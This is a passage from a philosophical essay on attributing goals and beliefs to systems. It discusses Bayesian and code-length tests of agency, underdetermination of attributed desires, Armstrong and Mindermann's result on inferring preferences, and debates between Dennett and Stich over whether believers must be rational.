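Philosophers who think mechanistic and intentional explanations of behaviour conflict could defend dividing the probability between them. Williamson, in *Mechanism and Rationality*, argues that the two are incompatible, a position called "explanatory incompatibilism". Orseau and colleagues instead conclude that every physical system can be described either way, and they want to know how much sense each description makes.

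McGregor and colleagues also present their theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge to the Bayesian approach. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some imagined environment, so a test for deterministic behaviour peculiar to agents would fail. A Bayesian comparison can avoid this problem by giving contrived goals very little weight.

### The posterior as a comparison of code lengths

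The best reply is to read the posterior as a comparison of two descriptions rather than as the probability that a system belongs to one of two kinds. Orseau and colleagues themselves note that its negative logarithm can be interpreted as a complexity or a relative loss. On this reading, a posterior of 0.999 for "agent" on the triangle's straight run means only that a code based on goals is 6.85 nats shorter than one based on reactions.

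The posterior can also serve as a rule for choosing a description. To predict the triangle's next move, an observer can average the two descriptions' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. Over the whole record, the average's total log loss exceeds that of whichever description predicts better by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This bound holds even if neither description can sensibly be called the true one. The observer can then treat the 0.999 as a measure of how far to rely on the goal, which is close to Dennett's practical advice about stances.

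On either reading, the number is no longer an answer to the question "Is it an agent?" It also doesn't reflect how efficiently the observer can apply each description. Orseau and colleagues say the answer should depend on this, but their formula counts only how well each description predicts.

### A reflex at the fork

In the earlier example, a creature came to a fork ten times and turned towards food eight times. Suppose the observer considers another explanation, that a reflex turns the creature towards the smell of food with probability 0.9. As long as the smell always comes from the food, this hypothesis gives every turn the same probability as the hypothesis that the creature wants food does.

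| | "It wants food" | "It turns towards the smell" | "It turns at random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.00098 |
| Code length in bits | 7.86 | 7.86 | 10 |
| Posterior without the reflex | 0.82 | – | 0.18 |
| Posterior with the reflex | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Assuming equal priors, the posterior probability that the creature wants food drops from 0.82 to 0.45, although the creature has done nothing new. More visits of the same kind would never distinguish the desire from the reflex.

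If "it wants food" means only that the creature turns towards food at this fork, the observer has counted one policy twice. But people who attribute a desire for food usually expect more. Suppose the creature has had plenty of chances to learn that the left branch contains only a cloth that smells of food, and that the right branch contains food in an odourless box. If it wants food and has learned this, it should turn right with probability 0.9, whereas the reflex would turn it left with probability 0.9. Each turn to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the desire by 9, so two such turns multiply them by 81. The test requires a creature that has had the chance to learn, because a hungry creature with no experience of the cloth would sensibly follow the smell too.

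Bennett gives a similar case of a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Because one kind of stimulus accounts for every episode, he denies that the behaviour supports attributing any thoughts about food. He also quotes Dennett as accepting that a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm" the intentional one, so Dennett sometimes let the two explanations compete. However, a simple mechanism disproves a claim about the creature's behaviour that observers can test, namely that the desire brings together episodes that have nothing simpler in common.

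We can express Bennett's point in code lengths. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state the goal of getting food and 8 bits to state a reflex. If the creature finds food only by smell, the reflex is 12 bits shorter, and a prior that halves with each extra bit favours it by 4,096 to 1. If the creature also finds food by sight, by sound and from memory, four 8-bit rules take 32 bits, 12 more than the goal, and the same prior favours the goal by 4,096 to 1.

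### How the prior brings in the observer

These figures depend on the language the observer writes the descriptions in. For a fully general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider the *Solomonoff prior*, which covers every program in some programming language and gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Some of these programs are general planners, which take a goal and a model of the surroundings and work out what to do. If the shortest planner is c bits long, anyone can redescribe an agent with an n-bit goal as a device of n + c bits by attaching the planner to the goal.

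The agent description can therefore never be more than c bits shorter than the device description, however long the record. If c is 20 and the two start with equal priors, the odds for "agent" can never exceed about a million to one. Orseau and colleagues point out that a Solomonoff prior's influence on predictions quickly fades as evidence comes in. Its influence on the choice between agent and device does not fade in the same way, because the device mixture includes the planner and eventually predicts just as well. The value of c also depends on the programming language, and nothing about the triangle determines which language to use. If planning is a built-in command, c may be only a few bits, and the evidence will barely favor "agent" even for an excellent planner.

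Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* penalizes programs for computing time as well as length. Roughly, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A planner that took a million times as long as a reflex would then get a penalty about 20 bits larger, so redescribing an agent as a device would no longer carry a fixed penalty. But Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture doesn't count planning time, so if only devices are penalized for their time, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by reducing the weight of an n-bit goal from 2⁻ⁿ to 2⁻²ⁿ. This correction is crude, because a short goal such as "win at chess" can still require enormous amounts of planning.

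It would be fairer to penalize each description according to the work it requires of the observer. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when a predictor has reason to think a system is well designed and doubts that they could practically predict it from its design or physics. A chess player facing a computer uses the skill they already have from choosing their own moves, rather than searching every possible game for the best move. For such a player, planning really does add almost no work, whereas a machine with no chess knowledge would have to do all of it. Orseau and colleagues mention that a prior could reflect an observer's computing limits and background knowledge, but they do not construct one.

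### Reference frames and slime moulds

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, which they call a reference frame. They adopt a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

Each part of the definition requires a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing. To decide whether a system originates its actions, an observer needs a causal model, and the choice of variables in that model can change whether the system counts as an agent. The observer also needs a way to rule out empty goals, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees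 could be said to have that goal. The observer must also decide what counts as adapting, because a working thermostat changes its output with the temperature but never changes the rule it follows.

Orseau and colleagues settle much of this in advance by assuming a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. Such choices can determine the result. In the fork example, an observer who recorded only smells and turns could not state the difference between wanting food and following its smell.

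Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. They themselves suggest that people might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain, which would make some frames better than others. They have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim. In physics, velocity also depends on the frame, but exact rules convert one observer's measurement into another's. Without such rules for agency, two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent cannot tell whether they are describing the same facts from different frames.

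Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats models of agents as ways of compressing behaviour, which scientists choose according to what they want to predict. One example is the slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nervous system that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist might model the density of each of its tubes like this:

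rate of change of density = α × (target density − density) + β × (sum of the differences from neighbouring tubes)

The numbers α and β set the strength of the feedback and of the flow between tubes. The rule is mechanical but contains a target, so it describes both a mechanism and a simple kind of goal. A developmental biologist might say that regions of the mould pursue local goals and coordinate with one another. In Hallgren's account, cognitive scientists would probably not call the mould an agent, because it has no working memory and doesn't represent its goals.

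Hallgren concludes that none of these models is simply wrong and that each suits different purposes. But some of them make conflicting predictions, so an experiment could show that one is mistaken. The control theorist expects the mould to learn nothing from one trial to the next, while the biologist expects it to adapt to new disturbances in ways that go beyond simple feedback. Hallgren also does not calculate any code lengths, so the paper does not establish which model compresses the mould's behaviour most.

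### The ball and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley try to show that intentional explanation grows out of physical explanation. They imagine a scientist who has no concept of a mind and thinks only about physical objects. She studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob has reached the spot beneath that chute by then. The scientist knows where the blob starts and how fast it can go, but not how it works.

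She wants to predict which side of the middle line the blob will be on after three seconds. If it will be under the left chute two seconds after that and cannot exceed its top speed, it must already be on the left at three seconds. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*, because she infers the near future from the present and the more distant future.

They also work out how reliable such reasoning can be. Suppose half of the releases should send the ball left, the ball comes out of the unexpected chute 1 per cent of the time, and the blob ends up under the wrong chute 10 per cent of the time. In 100 typical trials, 50 releases should send the ball left, and the blob can go right in at most 11 of those, so it goes left in at least 39 of the 50, or 78 per cent.

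The scientist could instead try to predict the blob from the angle and speed of the ball's release. But the slope is so uneven that the angles and speeds that send the ball left form a long list with no visible pattern, whereas the rule "the blob ends up under the chute the ball falls through" is short. If the ball always came out on the side it first rolled towards, she could predict the blob from that first direction, without mentioning where anything ended up.

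At this point the scientist's account of the blob includes something like a goal but nothing like a belief. McGregor and Chrisley then put the slope in a lead-lined box inside a vacuum chamber. Once the box is closed, the scientist switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. She reasons that no influence from inside the box can reach the blob, so it should move towards chute 1, as it would have without the field. Someone who said that the blob wanted to be under the ball and believed the ball was heading for chute 1 would make the same prediction, but the scientist makes it without any premise about beliefs.

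If this is right, an intentional explanation is a physical prediction that draws on regularities over a longer period, so it need not compete with a mechanistic explanation of each moment. McGregor and Chrisley think Dennett made the two stances look too separate. They also find his account of belief circular, and object that his Martian reasons only forwards from the present. That Martian would be just as puzzled by a person who saw a rock start rolling and correctly predicted that it would cross a line painted halfway down the hill.

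The rock is also a problem for McGregor and Chrisley's own argument. Suppose someone digs a pit near the bottom after the rock has set off. The rock crosses the line just as it would have without the pit, so by the scientist's reasoning it behaves as though it wanted to reach the bottom and believed the way was clear. They claim only that these states resemble beliefs and goals, but a rock is a poor candidate even for that. The blob differs from the rock mainly in how much information the goal saves the scientist. The blob's destination changes from trial to trial, and without the goal she would need the long list of release settings to predict it. If she could see a pattern in the list, she would not need the goal, so the saving depends partly on her.

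### Relative scores and real patterns

A score that depends on the observer can still carry information about the system, because the behaviour determines the result once the observer has fixed the hypotheses, the language and the boundary. In Orseau and colleagues' work, the same observer reached opposite verdicts, by wide margins, on a circling triangle and a balloon-seeking one. Giving "agent" a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would have changed the odds only ninefold, too little to reverse either verdict. The list of hypotheses matters more, since allowing for a change of goal reversed the verdict on another run.

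Under Dennett's compression test, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the plain record, so finding a second description does not make the pattern less real. At the fork, the hypothesis that the creature wants food shortens the record by the same amount whether or not the observer has thought of the reflex, and only the posterior changes. Observers would therefore learn more from the separate code lengths than from the posterior, especially if they also checked how much each description still shortened the record after the food lost its smell.

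## What to do when many attributions fit the same behaviour

Imagine a dog that always takes the action that gets it the most food. A second dog hates food, but it plans backwards and always takes the action that is worst for its own goal. Both dogs go to the same rooms in the same order, and would do so wherever anyone put the bowl. Occasional mistakes would not give the second dog away. Under the softmax rule, reversing the sign of every value and also of β leaves every probability the same:

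exp(−β × −value) = exp(β × value)

Different attributions can fit all the same behaviour, a problem called *underdetermination*. Zynda's rival credences for Ruth were an example from decision theory. Underdetermination can be fairly mild, as when one observer says a dog wants food, another says it wants company, and both predict it about equally well. The case of the two dogs is much more extreme, because feeding a dog helps it on one attribution and harms it on the other. An observer can also attribute a trivial goal to a dog, such as wanting only to make exactly the movements it makes. McGregor and colleagues proved that some attribution of this kind is available for any deterministic system. However, nobody could use it to predict a dog without already knowing what the dog will do.

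### Dennett's crossword

W. V. O. Quine argued that a translator who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears cannot determine whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since rabbits and their undetached parts always appear together. He thought there was no fact about which translation was right. This claim, called *indeterminacy*, is stronger than underdetermination, which allows that one attribution might be true even if no behaviour could reveal it.

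Dennett accepted indeterminacy for beliefs and desires. He illustrated it with a small crossword that has two complete solutions, which fit the clues about equally well. Asking the setter which is right would not help, because Dennett designed the puzzle to have both.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting the behaviour of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Brown may predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can count his mistake among the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Each is right in some of their disagreements, and neither can find a pattern in his failures that would improve his interpretation. Dennett concludes that both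 patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

Dennett therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit, since changing the temperature scale never changes a prediction. He also denies that an interpreter can defend just any claim about Ella. Someone who insists that she didn't know the gun was loaded may have to add that she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent a fantasy to explain that. Details of her condition just before she acted might favour Brown's interpretation, but Brown and Jones could use them only by switching from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance.

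A lasting tie of this kind looks fragile under Bayes' rule. Suppose that whenever Brown and Jones disagree about which of two things Ella will do, each gives his own prediction a probability of 0.8. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds for that man's interpretation by 4. If Brown is right in 55 of 100 disagreements, the odds shift towards his interpretation by a factor of about a million. The tie would last only if their success rates were almost exactly equal. Dennett could reply that Jones's interpretation may be easier to use, which could make up for slightly lower accuracy. Whether the two interpretations tie would then depend on how much an observer values ease of use.

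Dennett thought the chance of two radically different interpretations fitting equally well was negligible in practice. It is hard to make a crossword with two solutions because most letters have to fit two words, and a person's beliefs and desires have to fit far more. He agreed with Ruth Millikan that people's evolutionary and personal histories make such ties extremely unlikely. McCarthy had made a similar point about ciphers. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to replace each letter of the alphabet with another, but Claude Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of enciphered English are usually enough to leave only one sensible solution.

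However, a codebreaker can rely on this only if the key is short and the message is in ordinary language. If each letter can have its own substitution, a thirty-letter message can be decoded as any thirty-letter text. An observer who can interpret a system in any way at all has the same freedom.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam used this freedom in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary object goes through the states of every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven steps. A rock exposed to outside influences is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so it goes through seven different states in that time. Putnam defines A as being in the first, third, fifth or seventh of these states, and B as being in the second, fourth or sixth. Under these definitions,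 the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained some pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program. If having beliefs were only a matter of running the right program, and such a pattern were enough to run one, the wall could have any beliefs we liked.

The standard reply, which David Chalmers developed in detail, is that Putnam's definitions describe only what the rock actually did. Running a program also requires that the computer would have gone into the right state if it had started in a different state or received a different input. Virgo and colleagues' consistency test includes this requirement because it covers every input a machine could receive. Any theory that starts from a policy also includes it.

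Chalmers found that this requirement alone was too weak. If a rock contains something that works as a clock, and something like a dial that records its starting state, it can still be read as running any automaton that takes no inputs. He also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. This excludes most arbitrary readings of rocks, but neither requirement distinguishes the two dogs by their behaviour, since they would do the same thing in every possible situation.

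### Any goal fits if the planning can be anything

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked whether a computer could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

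Even if an observer knows an agent's whole policy, π, and exactly how actions change the environment, every reward function is compatible with that policy. This result assumes that the policy is deterministic and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Such a planner looks contrived, and one might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. They consider three such pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

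| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | Follows π whatever the rewards are |
| To do what they do: the action in π has a reward of 1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what they do: the action in π has a reward of −1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

We can turn a program for any compatible planner and reward function into any of these three combinations by applying the planner to the reward function to get π, then adding a few instructions. If those instructions take at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible combination. Negating both the planner and the reward function is just as easy, and describes a person with the opposite desires and the same behaviour.

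These results require a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gives the true combination a one-character name, but they would already have to know which combination was true. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that penalizing slow programs, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does, would not help, because following π directly takes hardly any extra time.

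They conjecture, but did not prove, that the combination people would consider reasonable is more complex than these three, and they give several reasons. A description of it would have to specify every bias exactly, including why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which choices are irrational, and people disagree about that. Nobody has found a simple method for deriving such a description from behaviour.

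Arguably, this shows that a reasonable description is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour itself. If people's actions do come from an imperfect planner applied to their desires, the shortest program for π might compute them the same way. The three strange combinations all contain π, so they would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits would favour the reasonable description by about 1,000 to 1.

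The objection is a good one, but it works only if the shortest program for human behaviour divides into desires and planning the way people ordinarily divide them, and nothing guarantees that it does. Even if it did, the description of the food-loving dog would be shorter than that of the food-hating one by only a couple of minus signs, and a programming language built around minimising could reverse the result.

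### What each remedy excludes

Suppose a dog goes every evening to the kitchen, where its food is, and an observer says that it wants food. The table lists four rival attributions and shows which ones each proposed remedy would exclude.

| Remedy | It hates food and plans backwards | It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule | It wants only to do what it does | It wants to be in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
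| Lewis's charity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural contents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simplicity prior | Barely | No | No | No |
| Known environment | No | No | No | No |
| Only goals about outcomes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Observation in more situations | No | No | No | Yes |

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we attribute to a subject the desires we would have had after living its life. We would want food after living a dog's life, so the principle excludes the first three rivals in the table. It excludes more rivals than any other remedy, but its results also depend most on who is interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choices were rational in a gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. The principle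 is also difficult to apply to a slime mould, because it is hard to say what we would have wanted after living its life.

Lewis later added a preference for natural contents, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Putnam had also argued that one can reinterpret the words of any ideal theory to make it come out true, and Lewis replied that words refer to the most natural of the things they might refer to. "Green" means green, and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards", even if both meanings fit everything a speaker has said so far. If we apply the same preference to goals, we say that the dog wants food, not that it wants food until next Tuesday and stones after that. A goal defined by a long list of movements is even less natural. But avoiding food is just as natural a goal as getting it, so the preference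 doesn't help us choose between them. Lewis also treated naturalness as a basic fact about the world, so he gave observers no way to calculate it.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent knows its real environment. This assumption excludes many of the imagined environments that McGregor and colleagues allow, but none of the rival attributions in the table, which are all compatible with the real kitchen. It also prevents the observer from attributing false beliefs, such as the dog's belief about its moved bowl.

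An observer can also restrict the possible goals, as Orseau and colleagues did when they picked four balloons by hand. Allowing only goals about outcomes excludes goals of making certain movements, as long as the outcomes do not include a record of those movements. But if the planner is unrestricted, the dog may still hate food and choose actions that work against its goals. The observer has to restrict both the planner and the goals, because even with a perfect planner, any behaviour can be explained by the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

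### Watching in more situations

Some rival attributions fit only the behaviour seen so far, and a new situation can separate them. Moving a dog's food from the kitchen to the garden, for example, can show whether the dog wants the food or wants to be in the kitchen. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied observers who choose the environments in which they watch an agent. They proved that an observer who can change the effects of actions in any way needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. The scale of the rewards remains undetermined, but this is as harmless as it was for Ruth's utilities.

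Observers can rarely choose environments so freely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments may be enough if the agent follows a rule like softmax. The two must differ suitably, either in what the actions do or in how much the agent discounts later rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition and proves that it holds exactly when several agents' behaviour determines their shared reward function up to a constant.

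The observer may not know how patient the agents are. Suppose two dogs with the same desires can have a biscuit now or a meal one step later. The observer works out from how often each dog waits that the delayed meal is worth 1.8 biscuits to the first dog and 1.2 to the second. If an immediate meal is worth 2 biscuits, the first dog multiplies the value of anything one step away by 0.9 and the second by 0.6. If it is worth 3, they multiply by 0.6 and 0.4. Both explanations fit the dogs' choices perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about a new choice between an immediate meal and something worth 2.5 biscuits.

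*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes the same problem in a simple simulated environment. When the researchers observed only two agents, they could find a reward function that fitted the behaviour whatever discount rates they assumed. About 40 per cent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

More observation would resolve this case, because the two explanations predict different outcomes for the new choice. But all these results assume that the agents are rational, or irrational only in a known way. Without that assumption, the hypothesis that the dog hates food fits the results of every experiment as well as the hypothesis that it loves food.

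### What an explicit prior adds

A Bayesian has to state the prior probability of each attribution, and can then calculate how much of a conclusion comes from the evidence. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.999 to the dog wanting to be in the kitchen and 0.001 to it wanting food. Someone then moves the food ten times, and the dog follows it every time. If the dog errs 10% of the time under either hypothesis, the odds shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and now favour food by about 3.5 million to 1. But no amount of watching can change the relative odds that the dog loves food or that it hates food and plans backwards, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. An observer who starts with 0.999 for the first and 0.001 for the second will keep those probabilities, as will one who starts with 0.5 for each.

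The explicit prior lets other people see where the two observers disagree and which of their conclusions depend on that disagreement, but it doesn't show which observer is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the theorem's authors, compares this with a theory that invisible angels move particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angel theory, so anyone who only wants predictions can use either. The choice matters more when someone intends to give an agent what it wants. One commenter on the essay describes a person who drinks coffee every day. They may want the coffee, or they may want to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour, but a helper would bring coffee in the first case and try to help the person drink less in the second.

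Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which desires are likely. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and infer that people must share some of these assumptions. That agreement is weak evidence that the assumptions are true, since people who shared false assumptions would agree just as much.

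Dennett would appeal to natural selection, which he thought had designed animals to want what is good for them. This gives us a good reason to expect dogs to seek food. But selection can favour one animal over another only if they differ in how well they survive and reproduce. If the two dogs' brains take the same resources to grow and run, the dog that hates food will eat just as well as the other and leave as many puppies.

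## Must the system be rational?

An observer who assumes that a dog plans sensibly can rule out the idea that it hates food and plans backwards. Dennett's predictor begins with the same assumption and relaxes it only when the system makes mistakes. But people make a lot of mistakes, and many make the same ones. If attributing beliefs means treating the believer as rational, it is unclear what an observer should say about someone who reasons badly.

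### Two cents short

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) describes a neighbourhood boy who sells Stich lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, people first look for something the agent didn't know or something it wanted more, and only later question its rationality. On this account, Stich would have to suppose that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he means to cheat. But Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums.

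Stich thought we would lose a great deal if we could attribute only rational beliefs. Suppose an astronaut can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity, and sends the craft into a spin. We would ordinarily explain the spin by the astronaut's oversight, but that explanation makes no sense for an ideally rational system, which would believe everything that follows from its other beliefs.

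Dennett replied to Stich in "Making Sense of Ourselves", published in *Philosophical Topics*. He supposed that the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush and hand over two more cents. We expect the surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, and the two cents because we think he wants to be honest. So we still rely on his rationality for most of what we predict about him. But assuming he is rational doesn't explain the mistake, and Dennett had earlier held that such mistakes have no coherent description in terms of beliefs.

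Dennett also denied that being rational means being consistent or believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) quotes his answer when it comes to what it does mean, "I don't say". This protects Dennett from the astronaut example but makes his advice to expect the rational action much less definite.

### Errors that people share

*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) discusses a puzzle studied by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Suppose four envelopes show A, D, 4 and 7. Which must you turn over to find out whether every envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In a version that used circles, only five of 128 university students chose correctly. The most common mistakes were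 equivalent to choosing A and 4, or A alone.

If the students had picked at random from the 16 possible sets of envelopes, about eight would have been right. They did worse because their mistakes clustered on particular answers. They also understood the task, and some defended their choices vigorously, so it seems natural to say that they believed the wrong thing. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people answered correctly, so it is hard to say that people simply can't reason about such rules.

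Dennett expected natural selection to make believers largely rational. Stich objected that selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. He cites an experiment in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After one such episode, the rats avoided the flavour. Stich says they behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill. He suspects that wild rats often form false beliefs of this kind, because many of their illnesses don't come from food.

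This example is less of a problem for theories that use degrees of belief. If a safe meal is worth 1 to a rat and a poisonous one is worth −100, the rat should refuse the food whenever it believes the chance of poison is above about 1 per cent. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it believes anything false.

Stich proposed that we attribute beliefs by comparing others with ourselves, not with an ideal of rationality. We can easily describe mistakes we can imagine making. But suppose a safety worker, Otto, has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees it flash, but says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We would look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake. This account replaces Dennett's view, since it makes what we can attribute to someone depend on how much they resemble us. It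 explains our reactions to the boy and Otto well, but offers little guidance about slime moulds or Martians.

### A vacuum cleaner without rationality

Datteri argues that people can attribute mental states to a robot without attributing rationality to it. Suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on. Its owner may think the robot believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. To predict what the robot will do, the owner must also assume something about how these states lead to action. Dennett would assume that the robot will do whatever is most rational. Datteri suggests that the owner could instead assume a rule that the robot turns towards a room if it wants to recharge and believes the station is there.

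The owner can use this rule without judging whether it is rational. They could also use a rule for bad reasoning. For example, a robot might believe that every Friday is laundry day and that today is laundry day, and wrongly conclude that today is Friday. Datteri calls this approach a kind of "mentalistic design stance", which attributes beliefs to a system but treats them like parts of a mechanism.

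He thinks psychologists have overlooked this possibility when testing whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. One questionnaire shows 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene, iCub leans towards another player's cards, and people choose whether to say it was trying to cheat or was unbalanced for a moment. Those who choose cheating may have attributed a desire to iCub, but this doesn't show that they expect it to act rationally.

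Datteri takes no side in the dispute between Dennett and Stich. He shows that an observer can predict a robot from its beliefs without using the concept of rationality, which replaces a central part of Dennett's strategy. But the observer still needs a reason to call a particular state a desire to recharge. If that state always made the robot turn away from where it believed the charging station was, we could just as well call it a desire to avoid the station. The state in Datteri's example seems to count as a desire to recharge largely because it leads the robot to do something sensible.

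### Noise and bias

Formal theories usually allow for irrationality by adding an error rate or using the softmax rule. Dennett was wary of fixing a permissible level of error, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it has no more than a set number of illegal moves. The comparison doesn't fit an error rate that an observer estimates from behaviour, because a wrong turn at the fork still counts as wrong, and the rate is only how often the observer should expect one. Such a parameter extends Dennett's view by making precise his advice to start with perfect rationality and revise downwards.

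But the softmax rule treats mistakes as noise, which describes Wason's students poorly. Unless β is negative, the best answer is at least as probable as any other, so the rule can't predict that the students will do worse than chance or that they will prefer two particular wrong answers.

An observer can instead model the bias. Suppose the lemonade boy gives the right change to twelve customers and two cents too little to eight others. An observer who treats his mistakes as noise, with 20 wrong amounts equally likely, needs about 4.3 more bits to encode each mistake than one who expects every mistake to be two cents short. Over eight mistakes, modelling the bias saves about 35 bits. Specifying which of the 20 wrong amounts the boy tends to give takes 4.3 bits, so the net saving is about 30 bits.

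Attributing a bias to the boy after a single mistake would have saved no bits overall. Giving him a separate bias for each mistake wouldn't either, because describing the biases would take as many bits as they saved. Without some penalty for complexity, a model of bias can fit any behavior.

Biases can also be hard to distinguish from desires. A boy who wants to cheat some customers out of two cents, and does so perfectly rationally, could behave the same way as an honest boy who subtracts badly. Dennett's reply suggests a test. If someone points out the mistake, the honest boy should be surprised and correct it. But if the observer can add any further bias to explain the boy's reaction, different combinations of bias and desire can again explain the same behavior.

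A model of bias extends Dennett's view if it makes a few corrections to an otherwise rational plan. Dennett accepted that people predict lapses, such as a chess opponent forgetting about a knight once the queen has moved. But he thought that giving such predictions rigorous scientific support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. The more of a person's behaviour an observer predicts from a list of biases, the less the observer is using the intentional stance.

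### The absent-minded driver

Some failures result from limits that better reasoning can't remove. Theorists can account for these limits by subtracting a penalty for thinking and memory use from an agent's utility. McGregor and colleagues instead compare the agent only with others that have the same limits. An attribution is then permissible if no policy within those limits has a higher probability of success than the agent's.

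They illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem introduced by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and a driver wants to take the second one. The driver has no memory, and so can't tell whether any exits have already gone by. The only option is to continue with the same probability p at every exit. To succeed, the driver must continue once and then leave:

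P(success) = p × (1 − p)

The driver succeeds with probability 0.09 if p is 0.9, 0.21 if p is 0.7, and 0.25, the maximum, if p is 0.5. A driver who always continues or always leaves never succeeds. The best memoryless policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit.

This is consistent with McGregor and colleagues' theorem that a random policy is never the only optimal one, because the theorem is about optimality among all possible policies. Passing the first exit and taking the second always succeeds, but that policy requires memory, so the restricted class doesn't include it.

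An observer can explain the coin tosses by attributing to the driver the belief that the second exit is the right one. If the driver passes the first exit, value-laden filtering (the Bayesian rule that also assumes success hasn't yet occurred) updates this to the belief that the next exit is the right one. The driver will still toss a coin, and so succeed with probability 0.5. Under the updated belief, a memoryless driver who left with probability 0.9 would succeed with probability 0.9. Tossing a coin is no longer optimal, so the updated belief isn't a permissible attribution.

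McGregor and colleagues say that no attribution to this driver updates by value-laden filtering. This is slightly too strong, because an observer could attribute the belief that success is impossible. That belief makes every policy optimal and never has to change, but attributing it doesn't explain why the driver tosses a coin. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a machine with limited memory whose best policy is deterministic. Updating fails there too, so randomness isn't the cause of the problem.

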